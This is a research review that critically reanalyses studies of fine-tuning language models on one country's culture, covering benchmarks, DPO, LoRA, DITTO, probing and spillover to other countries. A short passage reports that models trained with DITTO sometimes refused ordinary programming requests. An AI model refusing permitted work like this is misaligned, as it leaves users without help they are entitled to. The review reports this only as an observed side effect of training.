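# Training a Language Model on One Country's Culture: Effects on That Country, on Others and on General Reasoning

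## What it means to change one country's representation, and how it is tested

A language model is a program that writes by predicting one fragment of text after another. Cultural fine-tuning trains such a model further on material from a single country and aims to improve how it handles that country's customs, facts or values. Developers have a reason to try it because general-purpose models answer questions about some countries much better than others. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen models on short questions about everyday life. The models averaged 79% on questions about the United States, asked in English, and 12% on questions about Ethiopia, asked in Amharic.

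*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) contains 3,125 prompts with a missing word, covering the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. For example, the word missing from the end of "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually" is "red", and it becomes "white" if "American" replaces "Chinese". Yin, Bansal and colleagues scored each candidate word by how probable the model made it, then subtracted the score the same word gets when the prompt names no country, to isolate the effect of the country's name. Without this subtraction, "knives" might outscore "chopsticks" simply because it is more common in the text that models learn from.

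People use "a model's representation of a country" to mean either that effect or the model's cultural encoding of the country. Cultural encoding is the information about the country's culture that a researcher can read from the model's internal activations, whether or not the model uses it in its answers. The strongest published claim concerns both. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) report that training on examples from the United Arab Emirates improved only the encoding of that country, but improved answers about all the countries.

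### Knowledge, norms and survey values

"Culture" covers several things, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, define cultural knowledge as information that people pick up through education or practical experience. Some of it is factual. For example, a rapidly rotating tropical storm is called a hurricane off the American coast and a typhoon off the Korean coast. Some is commonsense, such as whether tofu pudding is sweet by default, as in southern China, or salty, as in the north. Norms are rules or principles that govern behavior. Values are beliefs and goals that people rank by importance. These categories overlap, and researchers sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably.

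*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), a study of India and the United States, used different kinds of tests for knowledge, norms and values. It tested knowledge with questions like which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. It tested norms with short scenes. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner, and the model judges whether this was acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. It tested values with survey items such as "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

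Unlike the first two kinds of question, a survey item has no right answer, only a spread of answers in the population. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) therefore defines cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces that spread. A model can be far off, as one survey question in the study by Agarwal and colleagues shows. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 30% of Indian respondents said "very good" and 17% said "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Meta's Llama-3.1-8B matched neither country, putting 99% of its probability on "very bad".

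Researchers usually compare a model's values with people's answers to the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of attitudes that covers about 120 countries. They often condense ten of its questions into a position on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Papers from 2026 still use a wave that *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) dates to 2017–2021 and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) dates to 2017–2022.

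A gain in one of these might not bring a gain in another. A model can correctly answer knowledge questions about what Indians do without giving typically Indian answers to values questions, which call for an opinion. Learning facts about festivals would do little to change the opinions it gives. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the general-purpose model Mistral-3.1-24B got 81% of the Indian knowledge questions right, but on questions where Indian and American opinion diverge, its answers were closer to the American ones. A model's stated values can also differ from its conduct. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a model that endorses deference to superiors on a questionnaire and then drafts a blunt email to the boss.

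Even the knowledge tests have no answer key that everyone agrees on. For *BLEnD*, Myung and colleagues recruited annotators native to each country, and the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of 5. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), which extends the same benchmark to 33 datasets, accepts several answers to a question where annotators supplied them. The multiple-choice version of *BLEnD* is still useful because its wrong options are other countries' answers. If training on Mexican data pushes a model toward Mexican answers no matter which country the question names, its score rises for Mexico and falls for other countries.

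### How training changes the weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that it multiplies its inputs by. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them so that the model reproduces given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of fragments (tokens) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

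which is the log-probability of each correct token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A dataset of Chinese wedding questions would make "red" more probable after those prompts. It would contain no example of what to avoid.

Preference training supplies one. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, say "red" and "white". Older methods first trained a separate model to score answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip that step and train on the pairs directly, with the loss

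$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed reference copy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference copy. Training pushes the preferred answer's ratio above the dispreferred answer's. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.693. If the preferred answer doubles in probability and the other one halves, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight.

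That formula averages only over the training pairs. If every pair is about China, the reference copy restrains the model's answers to prompts about China, but the loss has no term for prompts about Kenya.

Either kind of training can alter all the weights or only a small added set, called an adapter. The common design is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and added the product of two thin matrices to it, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

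$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training updates 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would update almost 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first, and subtracting $BA$ after training restores the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so storage is no obstacle to keeping one adapter per country.

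Freezing $W_0$ protects the model's representations of other countries only while the adapter is off. With the adapter on, the layer adds $BAx$ for every input $x$, whatever country the text is about, and this changes the layer's output unless $BAx = 0$.

### Why the change reaches other countries, and what forgetting is

No country has its own compartment of weights. The weights that help produce "red" for a Chinese wedding also take part in answers about Indian weddings and in sums. A little calculus shows what follows. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the loss on the target country's examples, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_O$ the gradient for another country. A small training step of size $\eta$ against $g_T$ changes the other country's loss by roughly

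$$-\eta\; g_T\cdot g_O.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the training step improves the model's answers about the other country, even though the training never mentioned it. The step makes those answers worse if the gradients point in opposite directions, and has no effect on them only if the gradients are at right angles. Two sets of questions in the same multiple-choice format can also have similar gradients without reflecting shared customs, simply because both train the model to pick an option in the right way.

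Any such effect on other countries, good or bad, is spillover, and both kinds can occur at once. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared, weight by weight, the gradients for new material with those for material a model had already mastered. The two agreed for 25–50% of the weights and conflicted for 50–75%, so the sum was negative and the model got worse on the old material. The data were not about national cultures, but the split is a reason to distrust a simple average for "other countries", since it may hide gains and losses that cancel out.

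Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before further training. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that training on new data overwrites weights that earlier tasks relied on, so a language model can lose general knowledge and reasoning skills after narrow training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the numbers that turn the model's final state into a score for each token) of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. This may also hold for cultural data, which could be tested. If it does, a model further trained only on Indian text would be most likely to forget words that such text seldom uses, presumably including the names of Ethiopian dishes.

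### Reading a country from the activations

A model's answers show only the result of its computation. To produce them, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. These lists are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to see whether they can read some property from them. The tool goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a single country it is ordinary logistic regression,

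$$p(\text{Algeria}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. The language model itself does not change. One example from Almheiri and colleagues goes like this. The prompt says that a mother likes to cook a dessert as a good omen on a happy occasion, offers three ways to continue, and leaves the location blank. They take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer and train the probe to output the country, in this case Algeria.

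The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts labelled Algerian that are Algerian) and recall (the share of Algerian texts that the probe labels Algerian). A useless probe can still have high accuracy. With equal numbers of texts from thirteen countries, a probe that labels every text "not Algerian" is right 92% of the time, but its F1 is zero.

A high F1 means that the property is decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the model uses the information when generating text. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists as a standing criticism of probing that the method is correlational. In the dessert example, one option contains the word "khfaf", and a probe might score quite well using only the traces of such words.

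If researchers fit a new probe after fine-tuning, an unchanged F1 score shows that the other countries remained about as easy to separate as before, not that their encodings stayed the same. The new probe can adapt to hidden states that have all shifted or rotated together, so the score can hold steady even though the activations have moved.

### How general the general tests are

To check for damage outside culture, researchers use standard benchmarks. Three of them recur in the experiments on cultural fine-tuning:

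- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks, many of them in multi-step reasoning, that earlier language models found difficult.
- MGSM contains school-level arithmetic word problems in several languages.

MMLU is less neutral than its role suggests. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of its questions, fifty per subject, and the annotators marked 28% as requiring cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. One marked question asks which of four statements about voting behaviour in the United States is inaccurate. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and about three quarters of those concerned the United States. More than half of the marked questions needed only geographic knowledge, so 28% overstates the share that most people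 would call cultural.

The questions marked as culturally sensitive are also unevenly spread across subjects, making up 30 of the 950 questions (about 3%) in science, technology and mathematics and 68% in the humanities. Singh and colleagues ranked fourteen models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, then compared each ranking with the one from the full annotated sample. The rankings moved by an average of 7.3 positions on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest.

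A model fine-tuned on Indian material could lose points on MMLU because it has become worse at American civics. This is spillover onto another country, but a reader who sees only the overall score would mistake it for a loss of general reasoning. MMLU's culturally neutral questions, or arithmetic problems, are a better test of reasoning, though even word problems describe everyday life in a particular culture.

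### One claim, three questions

The claim about the Emirates therefore bundles together three things that can come apart.

A higher F1 for the Emirates, the target country, would show that its encoding had become more separable, while better answers about it would show a change in the model's behaviour. An experiment has to report both because neither result implies the other.

Measuring the effect on other countries takes more than comparing scores before and after training. It also requires the own-country advantage, which is how much more a country gains from training on its own data than from training on another country's. If Jordanian examples raise the score for the Emirates as much as Emirati examples do, the training has taught the model something, but it is hard to argue that it taught Emirati culture.

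The claim is easiest to misread on general reasoning, because the "reasoning performance" that improved across countries in the study by Almheiri and colleagues was performance on questions about Arab customs. Finding out whether the same training makes a model better or worse at algebra requires a separate test with no questions about customs.

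## Training on one Arab country and testing on thirteen

The finding about the United Arab Emirates is part of a larger experiment. Almheiri and colleagues adapted a language model with a handful of examples from one Arab country at a time and measured how its answers changed for that country and for twelve others. Arab countries suit this test because they share a written language, Modern Standard Arabic, so researchers can keep the language fixed while food, weddings and funerals vary. The experiment also has a practical motive, since Egypt produces far more online text than the Emirates. If Egyptian examples improved answers about the Emirates too, developers could serve small countries with data from large ones.

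### The questions

The test questions come from ArabCulture, a dataset that Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025) describe in *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*. Each item gives a one-sentence premise and three options for the next sentence. All three are grammatical and logically possible, but only one is right for the country. In one item, Bakhita performs Al-Na'eesh at her wedding, and the options describe it as a women's dance with sticks, with coordinated leg movements or with coordinated hair movements.

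Sadallah and colleagues hired two people from each of thirteen countries and asked each person to write 150 items. The writers had to be native speakers who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents were from there. The two writers from each country then answered each other's questions, and the researchers threw out every item the other person got wrong. That left 3,482 items, or roughly 250 per country, on twelve topics such as food, parenting, traditional games and idioms. Almheiri and colleagues put the total at about 3,200.

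The annotators also marked whether each item would hold in other countries, and an item counted as country-specific only if none of them thought it would. Overall, 46% of the items were country-specific, with shares ranging from 75.5% for Yemen and 74.3% for Egypt to 8.4% for Palestine and 5.9% for Jordan. The share for the Emirates is 35.3%. Because so many customs are shared, some spillover is built into the test. Most of the "Jordanian" questions are about customs that Jordan shares with another country, so a model that learned only Jordanian customs should still improve on other countries' questions.

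A model can be scored on these items in two ways. In multiple choice, the model receives the premise and the options labelled A, B and C, and its answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In completion, the evaluation software attaches each unlabelled option to the premise in turn, and the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gets a third of the items right either way.

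The same model can score very differently on the two formats. When Sadallah and colleagues tested the largest Qwen-2.5 chat model, with 72 billion weights, it scored 80% on multiple choice and 40% on completion. No open model in their comparison scored above 45% on completion. Completion is an imprecise test of cultural knowledge, because a sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are, as well as on whether it is true of Yemen. One advantage of completion is that a model can't raise its score by getting better at picking letters.

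### Twelve examples, two methods

Almheiri and colleagues set aside 10% of each country's items for demonstrations and tested on the other 90%. They took twelve demonstrations from each country, one per topic, each pairing a premise with its correct answer. They tried the demonstrations on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 are general multilingual models, while ALLaM and SILMA were built for Arabic.

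The researchers adapted each model in two ways. The simpler one is in-context learning, which puts the twelve demonstrations in the prompt before the test question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other is DITTO, which changes the weights. They chose these two for the main experiment after pilot runs with Emirati examples, in which DITTO did best on multiple choice and in-context learning did best on completion, ahead of plain supervised fine-tuning and plain DPO.

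Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced DITTO in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. They wanted a model to pick up one person's way of writing emails or articles from fewer than ten samples. People find it tedious to supply the hundreds of answer pairs that preference training normally needs. DITTO gets around this by treating the person's samples as better than anything the model writes itself. It works like this:

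1. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, for a small number of steps, produces a starting model.
2. That model writes several answers of its own to each demonstration's prompt. These become the dispreferred answers.
3. A few steps of DPO push the model towards the demonstrations and away from its own answers.
4. The updated model writes a fresh set of answers, and the process repeats from step 3.

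DITTO keeps using answers from earlier rounds. It assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the model has written, and that the model's later answers are better than its earlier ones. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an older answer, and 10% compare a newer answer with an older one. The reference copy in the DPO loss remains the model from step 1. When Shaikh and colleagues updated it every round, DITTO's win rate against other methods fell from 70% to 46%. They suspect overfitting caused the drop.

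Almheiri and colleagues kept the standard settings. They trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for 40 steps of DPO, sampling ten answers per demonstration and drawing new samples every ten steps. With twelve demonstrations, this gives 120 dispreferred answers per round for about four rounds.

DITTO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's own output. That difference may be in content, as when the model picks the wrong dance, or in form, as when it rambles, hedges or answers in the wrong format. The loss does not distinguish between the two. When a sampled answer is identical to the demonstration, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair has no effect on training. Shaikh and colleagues designed the method to transfer style, so it very likely also transfers the style of an exam answer.

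### What happened to the scores

The table gives each model's starting score and the average change in percentage points, over all thirteen source countries and all thirteen test countries.

| Model | Multiple choice, start | DITTO | In-context | Completion, start | DITTO | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 51.7 | +17.6 | +17.7 | 32.9 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 34.6 | +22.8 | +3.6 | 32.5 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
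| ALLaM 7B | 69.9 | +0.1 | −14.9 | 36.4 | −1.3 | +3.5 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8 | +1.1 | +0.5 | 32.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

DITTO produced large gains only on multiple choice, and only in the two multilingual models. Gemma, one of the two, had started near chance. The two Arabic models started near 70% and hardly changed. On completion, all four models stayed within about a point of their starting scores, and three of them had started at chance.

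Almheiri and colleagues report in the abstract of their published paper that twelve examples from one country improve performance in others "by 10% on average, within multilingual models". The nearest match in the table is the average of the four DITTO figures for Qwen and Gemma, which is 10.3 points. That figure averages gains of around 20 points in one format with gains of less than one in the other, so it describes neither very well. The average falls to 8.6 points when in-context learning is included, and to 3.7 when the Arabic models are included as well. All of these averages include the source country's own result, but this makes little difference because it is only one cell in thirteen.

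The effect was also more erratic than the averages suggest. DITTO with Jordanian demonstrations raised Gemma's multiple-choice score by 33.9 points but lowered ALLaM's by 12.8. ALLaM's score fell most on questions about Jordan itself, by 20.6 points. In-context learning lowered ALLaM's score even more, by 25 points on average and 35 on Palestinian questions when the demonstrations in the prompt were Egyptian. Spillover in this experiment can be large in either direction, and whether it helps or hurts seems to depend on the model at least as much as on any relationship between the training and test countries.

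The same in-context demonstrations that lowered ALLaM's multiple-choice score by 15 points raised its completion score by 3.5 points. They interfered with its choice of answer letters, apart from any effect on its knowledge of Arab customs.

### The probe before and after Emirati training

The claim about encoding rests on a much smaller experiment. Almheiri and colleagues applied their layer-by-layer country probes to Qwen, with "Location: None" in the prompts. Before training, Sudan and Jordan were the easiest to separate from the rest, and Palestine and Syria were much harder. They then trained Qwen with DITTO on the twelve Emirati demonstrations and compared probe scores before and after for the Emirates, Sudan, Syria and Palestine. The Emirates became easier to separate, while the other three stayed largely the same. Qwen's multiple-choice scores still rose by 18 points for Sudan, 21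 for Palestine and 12 for Syria.

This observation is real and interesting, but it comes from one training run on one source country in one model, and the comparison leaves out nine of the thirteen countries. It also lacks an easy control, which is to train on Jordanian examples instead. If that made the Emirates just as separable, the rise would have nothing to do with Emirati content.

The probe may have been detecting the writers' styles rather than their countries' cultures. Jordan was among the easiest countries for it to distinguish, though fewer than 6% of Jordan's items describe anything specific to Jordan. If the probe relied on distinctive customs, Jordan should have been among the hardest. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the models saw more about some countries in their original training. That may be true, but each country's items were also written by just two people, who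 have their own habits of phrasing and length. The Emirati items average 38 words and the Syrian ones 28. A probe could learn to recognise the Emirati pair of writers, with local words like "Al-Na'eesh" as a further clue. Even then, the score could still rise after training on a dozen more sentences by the same two people.

Even if the probe did track culture, its results would count against the idea that sharper encoding leads to better answers. The encodings of Sudan, Syria and Palestine stayed about as separable as before while the answers about them improved by 12 to 21 points, so something else must have improved those answers. That could also have been enough to improve the answers about the Emirates. Later experiments on the inside of models confirm that encoded information can go unused. Almheiri and colleagues take their result to mean that targeted training sharpens the encoding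 of one culture and indirectly benefits the rest. It seems just as likely that the same training had two separate effects.

### Whose data helped whom

We can test the idea of targeted training directly by checking whether countries gained more from their own examples than from other countries'. The averages in this part are calculated from the country-by-country results in the appendix of Almheiri and colleagues' paper, which does not report the averages itself.

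Write $G_{ij}$ for the change in the score on country $j$'s questions after adapting the model with country $i$'s demonstrations. With thirteen countries there are 169 such numbers for each model, method and format. The own-country advantage is

$$A=\frac{1}{13}\sum_{i}G_{ii}\;-\;\frac{1}{156}\sum_{i\neq j}G_{ij},$$

the average gain from a country's own data minus the average gain from anyone else's. Every country counts equally in both averages, as a source and as a test, so it does not matter that some countries' questions are harder or that some sets of demonstrations are better.

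When Qwen was trained with DITTO and tested on multiple choice, its score rose by an average of 17.7 points in the thirteen cases where the training and test countries were the same, and by 17.6 points in the 156 where they differed. Training on a country's own data helped more than training on another country's data did on average for seven countries, and less for six.

The Emirates, the country in the probe experiment, is one of the six. Its score rose 21.2 points after training on Emirati examples and an average of 22.7 points after training on examples from each of the other twelve countries. Ten of those twelve raised the score more than Emirati data did, Saudi data tied with it, and Libyan data did worse. The 1.5-point difference is about four questions on a test of roughly 255, which is too small to show that Emirati data is bad for the Emirates, but there is no sign that it was especially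 good. On the completion task, the Emirates lost 3.5 points, or about nine questions, after training on its own examples, the largest fall of any country in that run.

A probe showed the model's encoding of a country improving in only one case, and there the model's answers about it improved no more than they would have with Moroccan or Lebanese data.

The size of the gain depended on which country's questions were on the test. Scores on Emirati questions rose by 21 to 24 points no matter which country the training examples came from, while scores on Yemeni questions rose by 2 to 12.

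Own-country advantages appear elsewhere in the results, most clearly for completion with the demonstrations in the prompt. The next table compares the two cases.

| Model | DITTO, multiple choice: own data | Other countries' data | In-context, completion: own data | Other countries' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| ALLaM | −1.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
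| SILMA | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The two right-hand columns show the same pattern in all four models. In Qwen, twelve of the thirteen countries, all but Syria, gained more from their own demonstrations than from other countries' on average. The Emirates gained 6.2 points from Emirati demonstrations and an average of 2.0 from other countries'. The four models were given the same demonstrations and questions, so their results are not independent, but twelve out of thirteen is unlikely to be due to chance.

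In the DITTO columns, only Gemma has a notable own-country advantage, and its 1.6 points may mean nothing because Gemma's results vary so much from one source country to the next. DITTO did not produce a clear advantage on completion either. The own-country average there is within about 0.3 points of the average for other countries' data in three models, and about a point higher in SILMA. The DITTO results matter more for this report than the prompting results because DITTO changes the model's weights. The demonstrations had country-specific effects when they were in the prompt, but those effects mostly disappeared when DITTO used the demonstrations to train an adapter.

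### Examples from the United States and Indonesia

If Emirati, Jordanian and Moroccan demonstrations are interchangeable, it may be because Arab countries have a lot in common. To see how far the effect extends, Almheiri and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve demonstrations about the United States and twelve from each of two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua. They tested Qwen and ALLaM on the same questions about Arab countries.

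Qwen's multiple-choice score rose from 51.7% to 69.9% after DITTO training on the American examples. It rose to an average of 69.2% with Arab examples and to 67.2% with Indonesian ones (the paper gives the same figure for Aceh and Papua). In-context learning produced similar scores: 68.7% with American demonstrations, 69.1% with those from Aceh, 71.1% with those from Papua and an average of 69.3% with Arab ones.

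ALLaM scored higher with foreign examples than with Arab ones. DITTO raised its score from 69.9% to 73.3% with American data and to 71.9% and 72.6% with Indonesian data, compared with an average of 70.0% with Arab data. When the examples were placed in the prompt instead, its score fell to 55.0% with Arab examples and to 65.6% with American ones.

Twelve facts about American life seem unlikely to teach a model what people eat for lunch in Algeria. Almheiri and colleagues went back to the American examples and found that seven of the twelve did not conflict with Arab culture, which they offer as a possible reason for the transfer. But a custom can be compatible with Arab culture without carrying any information about it, and the other five examples did no obvious harm. They conclude that cultural similarity helps but is not required, although the multiple-choice results give little reason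 to think that it helps at all.

Completion with demonstrations in the prompt was again the exception, with both models scoring slightly higher with Arab demonstrations than with American or Indonesian ones. Qwen averaged 35.8% with Arab demonstrations, 35.0% with American ones and 34.2% to 34.5% with Indonesian ones. ALLaM reached 39.9% with Arab demonstrations and between 37.8% and 38.7% with the others.

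### Cultural knowledge or the answer format

The gains have two main explanations. The models may have learned something about Arab culture from one country and applied it to the others. Almheiri and colleagues favour this explanation, and write that the models seem to develop a broader understanding of Arab culture. Alternatively, the models may have learned how to take the test. Hair movements may be the option that best fits what a model learned about Al-Na'eesh from its original training text, but the model may still not give a high probability to C, the letter for that option. Some models favour one letter regardless of the question. Training that fixes such a fault would raise the score for every country at once, wherever the examples came from.

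Gemma's results are the best evidence for the second explanation. In the experiment by Almheiri and colleagues, untrained Gemma scored 34.6% on multiple choice, and DITTO raised this to 57.3% on average. But when Sadallah and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset without any training or demonstrations, it scored 58.7%. DITTO therefore only brought Gemma up to about its untrained score in the earlier paper, which came from the same university and shares two authors with the later one. For each of the other three models, the untrained scores in the two papers were within about three points of each other, so only Gemma shows a large discrepancy. A difference in the wording or layout of the prompt could be the cause, but neither paper addresses it.

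A score of 34.6% is also suspicious. In the tests by Sadallah and colleagues, four different models, including a 70-billion-weight version of Llama-3, scored exactly 34.3% on multiple choice whether or not the prompt named the region and country. A model that answered every question with the same letter would produce that pattern, because its score would be the share of items for which that letter is right. Gemma seems to have been doing something close to this. With twelve Lebanese demonstrations in the prompt, its multiple-choice score changed by less than a tenth of a point in nine of the thirteen countries. The same demonstrations raised its completion score by 3.5 points on average, so they did affect the model, but it kept picking the same letters on multiple choice.

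Qwen's untrained scores in the two papers are close (51.7% and 53.1%), so they don't provide the same clear evidence. Even so, something other than a lack of knowledge still seems to have lowered its multiple-choice score. When Sadallah and colleagues told Qwen which country a question was about, its score fell by four points, whereas ALLaM's rose by five, as one would expect of a model that uses its knowledge of the country.

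Three further results make more sense if the models were mostly learning the task:

- Twelve demonstrations about food alone worked better for Gemma than twelve spread over all the topics. DITTO gained 27.7 points with the food examples and 22.8 with the mixed ones. Food facts should not help with questions about funerals and idioms.
- The choice of examples from a country could matter more than the choice of country. Lebanese examples raised Gemma's score by 7 points when they covered all the topics and by 32 when they covered only food.
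- More cultural content added little. Almheiri and colleagues retrained Qwen with 100 randomly chosen examples per country instead of 12. The gain on multiple choice went from 17.6 to 19.3 points, and completion ended up half a point below the untrained model. The thirteen source countries also became more alike in their effects, with the variance in average score falling from 1.13 to 0.48. That is what one would expect if the earlier differences came from the luck of drawing twelve examples.

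The starting scores fit both explanations. ALLaM and SILMA may have gained nothing from DITTO because they already had knowledge of Arab customs, or because they could already answer multiple-choice questions properly. The lack of movement on completion is some evidence that Qwen did not learn about Arab culture, since after DITTO it assigned a higher probability to the true sentences for only 33% of the items, no better than chance. But even very capable models barely get above chance on completion, so a modest gain in knowledge might not register.

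Completion with in-context learning gives stronger evidence of cultural knowledge than multiple choice does. The models have no answer letters to pick, and three patterns in the results are what one would expect if the content of the demonstrations mattered. Countries gained more from their own demonstrations than from other countries', Arab demonstrations helped more than American or Indonesian ones, and countries nearer the source tended to gain more. Almheiri and colleagues correlated each country's gain with the distance between its capital and the source country's. The average correlation was negative in all four models, from −0.06 in SILMA to −0.25 in ALLaM, and the correlation for Gemma with Emirati demonstrations was −0.80. For DITTO on multiple choice, the average correlations were slightly positive, between 0.03 and 0.13, so if anything the more distant countries gained more.

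Even this effect may come from vocabulary rather than an understanding of customs. Demonstrations full of Gulf vocabulary make Gulf words more probable in the text that follows, which would favour the right option in many Emirati questions. The effect would still be country-specific, but shallow.

Almheiri and colleagues also tested whether countries more culturally similar to the source country gained more. They used an off-the-shelf model that represents the meaning of sentences to turn each country's items into a single vector, then measured how closely the vectors for any two countries lined up. On multiple choice with DITTO, the average correlation between similarity and gain was 0.28 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemma, but −0.07 for ALLaM and −0.27 for SILMA. The researchers suspect that the sentence model, being multilingual, represents similarity the way multilingual models such as Qwen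 and Gemma do.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from the test countries themselves rather than the pairing. Qwen gained about 22 points on Palestinian questions and about 10 on Tunisian ones, whichever country it was trained on, and the Palestinian questions are also more similar to the other countries' questions (0.89 on average, against 0.77 for the Tunisian ones). That pattern alone would raise the correlation. The correlation is therefore only weak support for the first explanation.

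I think the two explanations apply to different parts of the results. Knowledge of particular countries probably contributes to the small gains on completion with demonstrations in the prompt, but little or nothing to the large gains on multiple choice. On multiple choice, the models may have learned more than the format, since the demonstrations could also have taught them that the question was about local custom and that the most generic option was often wrong. But those are also lessons about the test, and an American example can teach them.

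A cleaner experiment would be to train the model on questions in the same three-option format but without cultural content, such as simple arithmetic, and measure how much of the gain remained. Another would be to score the country-specific items separately, because those are the only items on which a country's own data could be expected to help more than other countries' data.

### The missing test of general reasoning

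One stated aim of Almheiri and colleagues was to align models with regional culture while maintaining broader commonsense reasoning. But all their scores, including the "reasoning performance" that improved, come from questions about culture. They did not test Qwen on mathematics, logic, programming or academic knowledge before and after training, so it may have become better or worse at any of these.

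In their research on DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues noticed that models trained to write like a particular person sometimes refused to write programs, with replies like "I have no idea how to write code." They tested a version of Mistral 7B trained on a handful of one author's emails and blog posts. On a standard set of programming problems, the share it solved at the first attempt had dropped from 31% to 13%. They recovered the whole loss by switching the adapter off for programming questions, using the original model to identify those questions.

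Almheiri and colleagues used the same method, the same default settings and a similar number of examples. Their examples were exam questions rather than chatty emails, so the damage might well have been smaller. Models trained on other cultural data have had mixed results on general benchmarks, and nobody has published a general benchmark score for Qwen after training on the twelve Emirati examples.

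## Separate adapters for national cultures, and India's regional models

When Almheiri and colleagues trained an adapter on twelve examples from one Arab country, the model improved no more on that country than on its neighbours. Twelve examples may be too few to teach a model about a country. Four other studies looked at models trained for one culture at a time, with much more data. They differ mainly in how closely the training data resembled the test. In the closest match, both consisted of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in the country. In the loosest, developers trained models on Indian languages and hoped the models would also learn about Indian culture.

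### Thousands of questions about one country

Le Bellier (2026), in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and the multiple-choice version of *BLEnD*. The study covered six countries in three pairs: Spain and Mexico, China and South Korea, and Iran and Algeria. Each country had roughly 15,000 to 17,000 training questions. All national versions of a question were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so a model trained on what preschool children eat in Spain was not tested on the same question about Iran.

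Le Bellier used two alternatives to LoRA, both of which keep the original model frozen. Prompt-tuning puts 16 artificial tokens in front of every question and trains only the numbers that represent them, equal to about 0.001% of the model's weights. Prefix-tuning uses four artificial tokens but inserts trained numbers for them at every layer, so it trains almost 1% as many weights as the model has.

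The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six runs. The "other" columns average the five models trained on other countries.

| Test country | Untrained | Prompt-tuning: own data | Other | Prefix-tuning: own data | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 74.2 | 80.6 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| Mexico | 72.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| China | 68.1 | 81.4 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 |
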